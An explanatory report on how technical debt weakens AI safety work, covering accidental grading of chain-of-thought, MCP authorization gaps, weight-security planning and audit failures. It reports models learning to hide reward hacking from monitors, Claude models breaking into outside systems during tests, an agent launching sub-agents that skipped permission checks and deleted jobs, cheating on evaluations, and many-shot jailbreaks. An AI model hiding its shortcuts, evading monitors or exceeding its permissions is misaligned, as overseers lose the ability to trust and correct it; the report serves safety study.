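### Why overseers need reasoning that nobody has graded

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Safety researchers read it, or have another model read it, to look for signs of cheating or harmful plans. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper on OpenAI's o3-mini, reports that the older GPT-4o could catch reward hacking far more effectively when it read o3-mini's reasoning on programming tasks than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. OpenAI treats such monitoring as one of several layers of defence, along with safety training, behavioural tests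 and automated code review.

If the monitor is part of the reward, so that the model loses points whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating without writing about it. According to *CoT Monitoring*, this kind of training can still produce more capable and better-behaved agents when the optimisation is light. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical post about the company, summarises the paper's warning that models learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses if training rewards the cheating and punishes the explicit reasoning.

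*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

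Imagine that 100 out of every 1,000 solutions were shortcuts at the start, and that honest solutions never mention cheating. If the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in actual shortcuts, Google's percentages give:

| Per 1,000 solutions | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Silent shortcuts | 11 | 46 |
| Honest solutions | 900 | 874 |

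At the start, 911 solutions have reasoning that doesn't mention cheating, and 11 of them (1.2%) are shortcuts. At the end, there are 920 such solutions, and 46 of them (5%) are shortcuts. When an overseer sees no mention of cheating, the solution is now about four times as likely to be a shortcut. Someone who only counted suspicious words would see them fall by more than half and might conclude that the model had become more honest.

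Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. The model in that run mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This is a single comparison between small runs, and the size and speed of the effect are both likely to differ in a large one. The affected run was not part of any production model, so Google had no released model to repair. Dragan and Popa give the affected run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

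A model's reasoning is never complete evidence, even without such accidents. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls it a boon for safety research but warns that it can leave out what led the model to its answer. An accidental penalty makes this weakness worse, and the lab may be unable to measure by how much afterwards.

### Mistakes that reached released models

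Anthropic and OpenAI made related mistakes while training models that they went on to deploy. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by a group that studies AI safety, describes three incidents at Anthropic:

- Graders could see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided clearly whether it wanted to prevent this.
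- A technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.
- A separate error exposed it in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing.

If a grader can see the reasoning, the reasoning may affect its score, even if nobody asked the grader to judge it. This pressure is weaker than Google's penalty and may have had little effect. Anthropic also did not rely much on written reasoning when it assessed the risks, so Redwood Research did not take the incidents as typical of the company's safety work. But Redwood thought Anthropic should have changed its process after the first technical error.

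Redwood Research suspected that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimated that someone could have spotted the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of what the graders received. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of examples contain the error, the chance that none of the 100 does is

$$0.92^{100} \approx 0.0002$$

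or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error, which affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples. A more thorough method is to change the reasoning automatically, leave the rest of the attempt alone, and see whether the score changes. Redwood Research thought that a reasonably reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks to build, though it was guessing about Anthropic's internal systems.

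The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later built a program to detect this kind of error, scanned its past training runs, and found that some graders had received the reasoning after all. These graders scored 1.5% of the attempts in the affected training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, which assessed them in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

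OpenAI had good evidence that the damage was limited. Seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores. A measure of how well monitors could use the models' reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the error had not changed this measure, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In other experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning, nearly always on more samples than the accident had affected, and the properties it tested did not change substantially.

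The reviewer at Redwood Research found that this removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had raised, but described how a serious effect could have gone unnoticed. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those cases, this would happen in 15 of every million attempts (the review gives 150, apparently by mistake). The general measure would hardly change, but the model could still learn to stop mentioning the wish. The reviewer put the chance that the training had made the models hide misaligned goals or other worrying things at perhaps 3%. A percentage of attempts is also hard to interpret by itself, because the whole training run is so large that a tiny fraction of it may exceed the total training in most experiments on this question.

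These accidents may also matter less than ordinary training. Scoring only a model's final answers can still change how it reasons, because the model does not fully separate its reasoning from its answers. In the post about Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Claude models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents were not the main cause. If he is right, fixing the graders is worth doing but will not be enough to keep the reasoning reliable.

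In both posts, Redwood Research worries that new models could inherit flaws from earlier ones. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of earlier models, so a model that has learned to leave things out of its reasoning could pass this habit on. Omissions are harder to find in a dataset than mentions of goblins because there is no word to search for.

### What a lab can do with the affected model

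All of these problems began as mistakes. A reward that favours goblins is a bug, since nobody chose it to save time. It becomes technical debt when a lab knows about the fault but patches the model or leaves it as it is because a proper repair would take too long. The principal is the work needed to produce a model without the habit. The interest includes maintaining the patch, testing the model more carefully, and keeping its answers from passing the habit to later models.

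Retraining from before the mistake is the only way to remove its effects entirely, and the lab must also clean the data. Retraining uses computing time that could have gone to the next model, and it delays the release. The lab has less to repeat if the mistake happened near the end of training, as with the smaller error in Opus 4.6. But retraining produces a new model that may differ in other ways. According to podcaster Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, Shah said that building Gemini involves many interacting constraints, and that changing one can affect others unpredictably. Shah also said that a model's tendency to misbehave can shift a lot between versions. The lab would therefore have to repeat many of its safety tests, and might find a new fault in place of the old one.

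**Further training** takes less computing, because the lab keeps the existing model and adds examples or rewards that discourage the habit. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* notes that more varied safety training was among the measures that worked in Anthropic's study. However, the lab may remove only the part of the habit it can see. Redwood Research points out that selecting against the reward hacking a lab has observed may push a model towards hacks that are harder to observe. Similarly, a model trained to stop mentioning goblins might switch to imps, though a second text search would reveal that. Further training is particularly awkward for damaged reasoning, because rewarding reasoning that looks frank would mean grading the model's reasoning again, and the lab could not easily tell frankness from a good imitation of it.

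Better measurement could make further training more precise. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for calculating how much each training pressure contributes to making a trait more common. To find the Nerdy reward, OpenAI had to suspect it first and then compare answers. A method that ranked all the pressures might reveal such a reward during training, when going back to an earlier copy of the model would waste much less work.

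A prompt instruction takes minutes to write, and OpenAI could add one to Codex without changing GPT-5.5's weights. But it curbs the model's habit of saying "goblin" only in products that include it. Gizmodo describes a Google employee who ran agents on GPT-5.5 through Openclaw instead of Codex, and at least one of them used the word several times in one day. The instruction can also hide the habit from OpenAI if the company counts goblins only in Codex. An instruction would be a poor remedy for unreliable reasoning, because a reader may not be able to tell whether a model told to mention its shortcuts has mentioned all of them or only some.

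**Accepting the model** takes no extra work at first and is often reasonable, since the fault may be slight or the lab may be about to replace the model. It is easier for a lab that doesn't depend on the damaged property, as Anthropic largely did not depend on written reasoning. OpenAI based its case for accepting GPT-5.4 Thinking on the tests described above, which were reassuring but not conclusive. The debt would normally end when the lab retires the model, but it continues if its successor was trained on the model's answers. Before reusing old answers, the lab would need to know which ones came from the affected model and what to look for in them.

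## How does technical debt make safety measures harder to add or change?

A lab that keeps a flawed model can still put safeguards around it, such as system prompts, filters and limits on who may use it. Technical debt makes these safeguards harder to add or change when engineers have tuned several of them to work together, or when outsiders have built on an interface that lacked them. Protecting a model from theft can also depend on networks and buildings that the lab chose years earlier. The interface problem is the best documented, because researchers can measure it from outside the lab.

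### Layers of prompts and filters

Labs rarely rely on one safeguard. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, its members typically train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and restrict access to it. They test each safeguard separately to find its weaknesses, and also test them together because safeguards that work alone can still fail in combination.

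One reason is that engineers tune each layer to whatever the other layers let through. In an invented example, a product receives 1,000 harmful requests, and a team replaces its input filter with a better one:

| Harmful requests remaining | Old filter | Better filter |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the input filter | 200 | 100 |
| After the system prompt | 50 | 60 |
| After a check on the answers | 20 | 42 |

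Most of the requests that the old filter missed came with a false excuse, so engineers wrote the system prompt and the answer check to catch those. The new filter catches the excuses but misses requests in less common languages, which the other two layers weren't written to catch. The better filter therefore doubles the number of harmful answers, much as repairing one part of a correction cascade can make the whole system worse. The team can fix this by adjusting the other two layers, but it has to test all three together to discover the problem.

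This testing grows faster than the number of rules. A prompt with $n$ rules has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs of rules that might conflict, which is 10 pairs for 5 rules and 190 for 20. The second rule added only one pair to check, but the twentieth adds 19. An engineer in a hurry will probably test the new rule by itself. Replacing an old rule is harder still, because somebody has to know why it is there, and few rules have an origin as well documented as OpenAI's ban on goblins.

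Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, searched 93,142 public Python files that use language models through services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's for comments in which developers admitted to shortcuts. They found 6,042 such comments, or 1.8% of the 340,840 left after removing duplicates and irrelevant text. Of the 998 they classified by hand, 66 were about prompts, the largest category specific to language models, and 45 were about model settings such as temperature, the second largest. About four-fifths of the sample did not fit any of the categories specific to language models.

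Developers complained that prompts were unclear, too long, or used fixed text that should adapt to the user. In one comment, a developer explained that the program would "warn and give up" if the prompt was too long. Length matters for safety because a new rule has to fit into the prompt without weakening the others. Aljohani and Do cite research showing that models use information in the middle of a long text less reliably.

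Aljohani and Do then sorted 155 prompts by technique. Explicit instructions made up 37.7% of the cases they classified, and few-shot prompts, which show the model worked examples, made up 17.7%. (The abstract gives 38.6% and 18.1%, apparently because it uses a different total.) They conclude that these techniques are especially prone to debt, but they did not compare these figures with how often developers use each technique. Instructions may be the largest group simply because so many prompts contain them.

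The figures for AI companies have the same problem. Files that used only OpenAI's service contained 54.5% of the admitted shortcuts, but they also contained 57.9% of all the comments. Developers admitted to a shortcut in 1.7% of the comments in those files, compared with 1.5% for Cohere, another AI company, and 2.9% for Anthropic, though the Anthropic figure is based on only 37 shortcuts. OpenAI's share is large because many developers used its service, so it is not evidence of the quality of its models.

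*PromptDebt* is good evidence that developers knowingly leave prompts unfinished. However, its data dates from January 2024, the code it studies belongs to the labs' customers, and none of its categories concerns safety rules. The idea that layered rules slow safety work inside labs is an inference from how such layers work.

### An interface that outsiders had adopted

A lab cannot rewrite the code that thousands of other organisations have built on its interface the way it can rewrite its own prompts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard way to connect AI applications to tools and data such as email, calendars and databases. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, and an MCP client is the part of an AI application that uses them. Connecting ten applications to twenty tools separately would take 200 connections, but a shared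 standard reduces this to 30 because each application and each tool needs connecting only once.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that the first version of MCP did not require remote servers to check who was using them. This matters because a server may give an AI agent access to somebody's files or customer records. The omission made more sense for MCP's original use, where the server ran on the user's own computer. David Soria Parra, one of the protocol's creators, told the MLOps Community that the original version was all "standard IO", a way for programs on one machine to exchange text.

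Developers noticed early that the specification did not cover authentication. When one of them raised this in a public discussion called *Authentication*, someone replied that the designers had thought about it, but "definitely not enough to bake something into the spec yet". Others suggested several incompatible solutions. The designers settled on OAuth, an existing standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. The application instead receives an access token, which works like a temporary key.

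The changelogs from the Model Context Protocol (2025) and the Model Context Protocol (2026), together with the history by Zhou and colleagues, show when the main security rules arrived:

| Version | Main security change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
| March 2025 | First authorization rules, based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must state which server a token is for |
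| November 2025 | A safer way for clients to identify themselves becomes the preferred one |
| July 2026 | Clients must not reuse credentials with a different login service |

The June 2025 rule addresses a problem that arises when one application connects to many servers. Suppose someone's AI assistant uses a mail server and a weather server, and the weather server is malicious. If a token does not specify where it is valid, the weather server might obtain one that also opens the mailbox. The Model Context Protocol changelog says the rule is meant to prevent this. For a similar reason, a July 2026 change requires clients to check which login service issued a code before exchanging it for a token. Otherwise, an attacker might get a client to confuse two services. In their post on the release candidate, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) say that such attacks are more common when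 one client deals with many servers.

Each revision also gave the owners of existing servers work to do. Under the March 2025 rules, a server using OAuth had to issue tokens as well as accept them. *Simplifying MCP*, by the developers of the http4k programming library, says that people widely considered this too complicated, and the next version dropped the requirement. Anyone who had followed the March rules promptly had built a part they no longer needed. From June, servers had to announce which login service they used and check that each token was meant for them.

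The July 2026 security rules applied mainly to clients and login services. But the same release removed the opening handshake between client and server, and the session that let a server remember earlier requests, so servers must also change how they communicate to conform to the newest version. The Agentic AI Foundation expected most simple lookup servers to need only modest updates, but advised owners of servers that depended on sessions or long-running tasks to plan for a broader design review.

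One early convenience has become hard to remove because other software depends on it. The March 2025 rules recommended dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar application register automatically with a login service. This helps a protocol that has to work with many different applications, but it also lets a malicious application register if the service makes too few checks. Zhou and colleagues found signs of this feature on 1,118 of 2,428 servers that used OAuth. They could fully test 119 of the 1,118, and 115 of those had a flaw in how they handled registration. The maintainers deprecated the feature in July 2026 but kept it working for login services that do not support the replacement. Their new policy requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so this one will remain in the specification until at least July 2027.

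### How many servers had changed by 2026

Adoption of the security rules was patchy. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 working remote servers and published their results in May 2026:

| How the server checked its users | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| It did not | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 30.45% |
| A fixed password or key | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that the researchers inspected were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was an internal company server that exposed more than 5,000 customer records by mistake. An open server does not necessarily violate the Model Context Protocol, because the documentation still describes authorization as optional, though it strongly recommends it for servers that handle personal data.

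*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found that 91.8% of the 414 servers it examined in July 2026 lacked OAuth. The larger study found roughly 70%, but the two used different methods to find servers.

Adoption of the July 2026 version was also slow. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, randomly sampled 1,000 remote servers from the official registry. They contacted each server in October and again in November, using both the old and the new way of connecting. In November, they could identify the version of 549 servers without logging in, and 400 of these (73%) answered only in the old way. Seventeen still used the November 2024 version, which had no authorization rules.

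Of 422 servers that supported only the old version in October and could still be checked in November, 27 had added support for the new one. Sixteen of these were on a single domain. Excluding that domain, the rate was 2.7% a month. At that rate, it would take about two years for half of the remaining servers to add support. Two observations a month apart cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that the old version will remain in use for a long time.

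Large companies moved much faster. Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that cloud providers and tool makers announced support within days, and some released working products in that time. So the change was manageable for organisations with staff assigned to it. Upgrades were slow on the many small servers where nobody could order them.

A shared gateway can add a safeguard to many servers at once. Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, checks users at a gateway in front of all of them. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that none of Smithery's servers allowed access without a login, compared with 35% of the servers hosted elsewhere. The gateway's default setting probably explains this difference, rather than more careful owners. A lab could find it similarly easy to add a safeguard late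 if all its traffic already passed through one point it controlled.

### Why the designers started simple

In an April 2025 podcast interview, Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol*, two of the protocol's creators defended adding features in response to practical problems instead of designing everything at the start. One of them said "adding is easy. Removing is hard in protocol design". A mistake in a protocol is hard to undo without breaking other people's software.

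The protocol's history partly supports leaving authorization out of the first version. In November 2025 its developers added an experimental feature for long-running tasks to the core specification. Use in real products revealed so many problems that they redesigned it and moved it out of the core eight months later, and everyone who had adopted the first design had to migrate. The March 2025 authorization rules also needed simplifying by June, even though they were written after months of discussion. One of the protocol's creators admitted that they had designed authorization in a more top-down way than the rest. A scheme rushed into the first version might well have been worse, and many servers might still be using it.

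But the designers could also have released MCP only for programs on one computer and held back remote connections until the first authorization rules were ready in March 2025. That would have delayed remote use by four months, but people could still have discovered which tools were useful. It would not have prevented the later changes, but no remote server would have followed a specification without authorization rules. It is impossible to know whether MCP would then have become so popular. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main programming kits by July 2026.

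Leaving authorization out was therefore a considered decision, and prudent debt in Fowler's terms. Much of the later work fell on outsiders, because every server owner had to implement each new rule. If the update took two days per server, the owners of the 3,233 open servers in Zhou and colleagues' study would need about 6,500 working days in total.

### Security that depends on early choices

Protections against the theft of a model's weights are among the hardest safety measures to add late. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the lab's filters or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels. The report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

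*Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes the security levels. At level 1, a lab can defend itself against amateurs. Level 3 covers more advanced criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 is for a lab that a state's hackers treat as a priority target. The speaker said that model weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, though this would probably become less common.

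In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group from across the industry, published the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first standard for reaching Security Level 5, the highest level. It contains 43 controls and targets 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff because labs must plan these years ahead. Nevo had already proposed a national effort to reach this level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

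The central design choice in the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* is an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to outside networks, on which a lab would develop, train and internally use its models. Every site on the network, including remote offices, would have to meet the same physical security rules. If a lab's researchers routinely download software from the internet, or its training system shares machines with a public product, the lab must change these arrangements before it can disconnect anything, and every tool that relies on an outside connection adds to the work.

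| Measure | Can a lab add it late? |
|---|---|
| Remove weights from laptops and let fewer people reach them | Mostly, because weights are files that a lab can gather in a few places |
| Move development to an isolated network | With difficulty, because existing tools and habits depend on outside connections |
| Use secure buildings and specially chosen hardware | Only with years of planning |
| Keep training methods secret | Hardly at all once many people know them |

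The first two answers are inferences from what each measure involves. The third follows the task force's standard. The last draws on a separate RAND report. The report contrasts weights, which a lab can centralise, with the know-how behind them, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

The slowest measure determines how soon a lab can be secure. Suppose a lab needs 4 months to change its software, 12 to recruit and vet staff, and 30 to build a suitable facility. If it starts all three at once, it needs

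$$\max(4, 12, 30) = 30 \text{ months}$$

AI agents that cut the software work to one month would not make the lab finish sooner, because construction is the slowest part. If the lab had started construction two years earlier, only six months of it would remain, and staffing would become the slowest part at 12 months. The SL5 Task Force (2026) therefore wants labs to do the slow work early, so that they could reach security level 5 within six months of deciding to.

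A lab that puts research, products and office computers on one network because it is quicker takes on technical debt, since separating them becomes harder as more tools rely on that network. A lab without a secure building has not taken on technical debt in this sense; it has postponed an expensive purchase. Postponing can be sensible, because the lab may never need that level of protection or may learn more about what it needs, but the lab would be wrong to assume that it can buy a building as quickly as it can edit a prompt.

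### Whether debt causes the delay

None of these works measures how long technical debt delayed a safety change inside a lab. *PromptDebt* counts comments, and the SL5 standard is about planning rather than past delays. OpenAI estimated that dividing its database could take months or years, but that estimate does not concern safety.

The closest measurement is the survey by Wang and colleagues, but it covers only servers run by outsiders. It also records which version of the protocol they use, which doesn't establish how secure they are, because a server can use an old version behind a strong password or the newest version with no protection.

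Even in this case, the delay may have little to do with difficult code. Some owners have probably abandoned their servers. Many servers were evidently short-lived, since Padilla found that 41.6% of those confirmed in one round of testing had disappeared about three days later. Other owners may see no reason to upgrade while the old version still works. Wang and colleagues note that the specification sets no date for retiring it, and they cite research on the programming language Python, whose third version broke compatibility with the second. About eight years after Python 3 came out, 49 of 51 applications studied still worked with Python 2. Developers often wait until they have to act, even when the work is moderate. In research on retired AI models, most applications switched only after the retirement date.

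A better test would compare servers that depend on sessions with simple lookup servers, since the Agentic AI Foundation expected session-dependent servers to need much more work. If debt slows upgrades, owners of session-dependent servers should upgrade later than equally active owners of lookup servers. A lab could run a similar test on itself by recording when it decided on each safety change, when the change reached users, and how many other components it had to alter. It is fairly safe to infer that such dependence adds work, but this evidence doesn't show whether it typically delays a safeguard by days or by months.

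### When a quick patch is the better choice

There is a strong case for adding safeguards quickly, even untidy ones. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can keep patching new weaknesses as they appear, and a patch protects people while engineers work on something better. Suppose a fault produces 100 harmful answers a day. A prompt instruction could cut this to 30 today, while a proper repair would cut it to 5 but take 60 days.

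Without the patch, users see 6,000 harmful answers before the repair arrives. With it they see 1,800, so the patch prevents 4,200. But the patch may also delay the repair by making the fault look less urgent. Each day of delay leads to 25 more harmful answers, the difference between 30 and 5. The patch still does more good than harm unless it delays the repair by more than

$$\frac{4{,}200}{25} = 168 \text{ days}$$

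On these numbers, refusing to patch in order to keep the code tidy would be a serious mistake. Users would be worse off with the patch only if the lab neglected the repair for more than five months. That is quite possible when nobody is responsible for the workaround, given how long some admitted shortcuts remain in open-source projects.

Early release can also show a lab which safeguards it needs. The designers of MCP learned from real servers that their first authorization rules were too burdensome for server owners, which longer private design might not have revealed. This argument for early release is strongest when the release is small and the lab can still change everything that depends on it. It is weaker once outsiders have built thousands of servers, because the lab then needs their cooperation to fix the problems it finds.

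## How does technical debt make safety harder to verify?

Technical debt makes it harder to check that a safeguard works, because forgotten settings, old instructions and patched copies can leave even the lab unsure what it is running. It can also reduce auditability, which is how far someone other than the builder can establish what a system is, what it did and why. A reviewer needs to know which model, prompt, filters and settings were running, and whether the lab tested the same system it released. The reviewer also needs logs good enough to reconstruct events, and people who can explain each part. Debt, secrecy and lack of time can each take away any of these, but secrecy and lack of time explain more of the gaps that outside reviewers have reported than debt does.

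### Which system was running

Suppose a reviewer asks whether a chat product was blocking requests for help with weapons on March 3. The reviewer needs the model's name, that day's system prompt, the filter's threshold and the setting of every switch that can bypass the filter. If engineers keep all of this in one file and save every version, finding the answer takes minutes. But if someone changed the threshold by hand during an outage in February, and meant to record the change later but never did, the file is wrong and the reviewer has no reason to doubt it.

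According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors rather than by Anthropic, had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

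Without the logging, staff had no list of suspicious requests to review, and an empty list could mean either that nobody had asked anything dangerous or that nothing was being recorded. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's own report, says that Anthropic then ran a newer model over the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse in the 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from deliberate testing. It also gives the argument that serious help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated use. But the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, so many probably did use the models repeatedly, and the reassurance rests mainly on the later scan.

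Using one flag for two purposes is a common shortcut because it saves an engineer from adding a second flag. Here it may instead have been an oversight, which would make it a bug rather than technical debt. Either way, a reviewer who read only documents could easily have been misled, because Anthropic had built the classifiers and was running them elsewhere. Sending one forbidden request through a contractor's account would probably have revealed the gap.

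### Whether the lab tested what it released

A test system drifts from the product when engineers maintain the two separately. Suppose an evaluation team copies the serving code in January to start testing quickly. By June, engineers have made 40 changes to the product and copied 25 of them across. The team is then testing a system that no user has, and somebody must work out whether any of the 15 missing changes matters. Testing an intermediate version of a model, as OpenAI's testers sometimes did, leaves a similar gap between the system tested and the one released.

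The written description of a test can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests, all built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Although a misconfiguration is not necessarily technical debt, anyone who relied on the instructions would have been wrong about where Claude's attacks were going.

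Changes to the testing tools make it harder to compare one model with the next. METR found five runs in which Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on its tasks and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) cautions that its infrastructure had changed between the two models and that it had not looked for cheating in exactly the same way. Some of the increase may therefore come from the tools. Rerunning the older model on the new tools would show whether it does, if that model still runs on them.

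A fault in one test can also lower confidence in the others. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on covert sabotage had some methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse at sabotage than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

### Reconstructing what happened

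According to the blogger's commentary, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Legacy instructions led the agent to start other agents with a setting that skips permission checks, and one of those agents deleted many jobs (programs that people had submitted to the cluster). Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, so it learned of the problem from the missing jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

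Only part of this is technical debt. The commentary attributes the skipped checks to instructions that nobody had revisited, which fits the definition. The records were missing because of gaps in monitoring coverage, which cleaning up the instructions would not have fixed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

Even when logs exist, they can be hard to search. Anthropic first looked for the break-ins during its hacking tests by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It relied on an AI agent's search because there was a lot of material and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed some transcripts containing the fourth incident, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million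 transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic says its first search was narrower because it was rushed, not because the code was messy. But a reliable label on each transcript, showing whether the test had internet access, would have made the search much smaller. The label would have had to come from the network itself, because the tests' description of their settings was wrong.

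### People who can explain each part

Reviewers often learn more by questioning staff than by reading files. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its own conclusions would depend on, and asked which ones Anthropic could confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Another was that METR could use the model in every way that brought out its full abilities.

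METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recounts that Anthropic first said training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its own report. The people who gave the first answer apparently did not know enough about what the training code had done, and nothing suggests that they were dishonest.

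METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It had done one interview by publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One employee can confirm only the parts of a system they know, and a lab with a lot of technical debt may have parts that nobody understands. OpenAI's product team could ask Codex to explain the million lines of code its agents had written, but an outside reviewer would have to check that explanation.

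Some questions about a model's behavior have no good answer even when the system has little technical debt, because explaining why a trained model behaves as it does is still largely an open research problem. Anthropic told METR that Opus 4.6's tendency to acquire API keys (passwords that programs use to reach online services) had no clear source. Better training records might narrow down the source.

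### Why a few tests cannot cover every configuration

Each abandoned on/off setting doubles the number of configurations that a thorough reviewer would have to test. Ten on/off settings produce 1,024 configurations, so testing 50 of them covers less than 5%.

This is less hopeless than it sounds, because many faults need only one or two particular settings to appear. Six well-chosen tests can try every pair of settings in all four of its combinations. With settings named A to J, one way to do it is:

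| Test | Settings switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each setting is on in three of the last five tests, and no two settings are on in the same three. Any two groups of three tests out of five overlap, so every pair of settings is on together at least once. Because the groups differ, each setting in a pair is also on at least once while the other is off. Both are off in test 1.

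Tests can still miss a fault that needs three conditions. In the invented chat product, code that resent requests after blank answers sometimes let a harmful answer past the safety filter. Suppose setting A turns on that code, B turns on the filter, and J makes the model's answers vary. With J off, the second answer is the same as the first, and the filter catches it again. None of the six tests has A, B and J on together, so all six pass. Any other six tests would also miss at least one combination of these three settings, because there are eight.

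Adding tests helps quickly. A randomly chosen configuration has A, B and J all on one time in eight, so the chance that 50 random tests all miss this combination is

$$\left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^{50} \approx 0.001$$

The share of configurations tested is a misleading measure, since 50 tests that cover under 5% of them will almost certainly include one with the fault. But those tests may not reveal it. If the fault affects one answer in 1,000, a test of 100 questions will miss it about 90% of the time.

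A forgotten setting is a bigger problem than many known ones. A forgotten eleventh switch will probably stay in the same position throughout testing, so testing all 1,024 combinations of the ten known switches would cover only half of the 2,048 real configurations. Anthropic's internal flag could have had this effect. Any number of tests with the flag off would have provided no evidence about the platforms where it was on. Many real settings also have more than two values. For example, the fault that dropped Claude's most probable token depended partly on how many requests a chip processed together.

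### When safety evidence expires

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. It breaks that conclusion into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, such as test results. The evidence describes the system at the time of the test, so it can stop applying when the system changes:

| Change | Evidence to check again |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model | Nearly all tests of its behaviour and abilities |
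| A new tool, such as a web browser | Tests of how much harm the model could do without the tool |
| A longer context (the text a model can take in at once) | Tests that used only short conversations |
| A new filter threshold | Tests of the filter and of other safeguards tuned to it |

Context length matters partly because of many-shot jailbreaks, in which an attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model obeying harmful requests. A longer context has room for more examples, so a model that resisted the attack before its context was extended may not resist it afterward.

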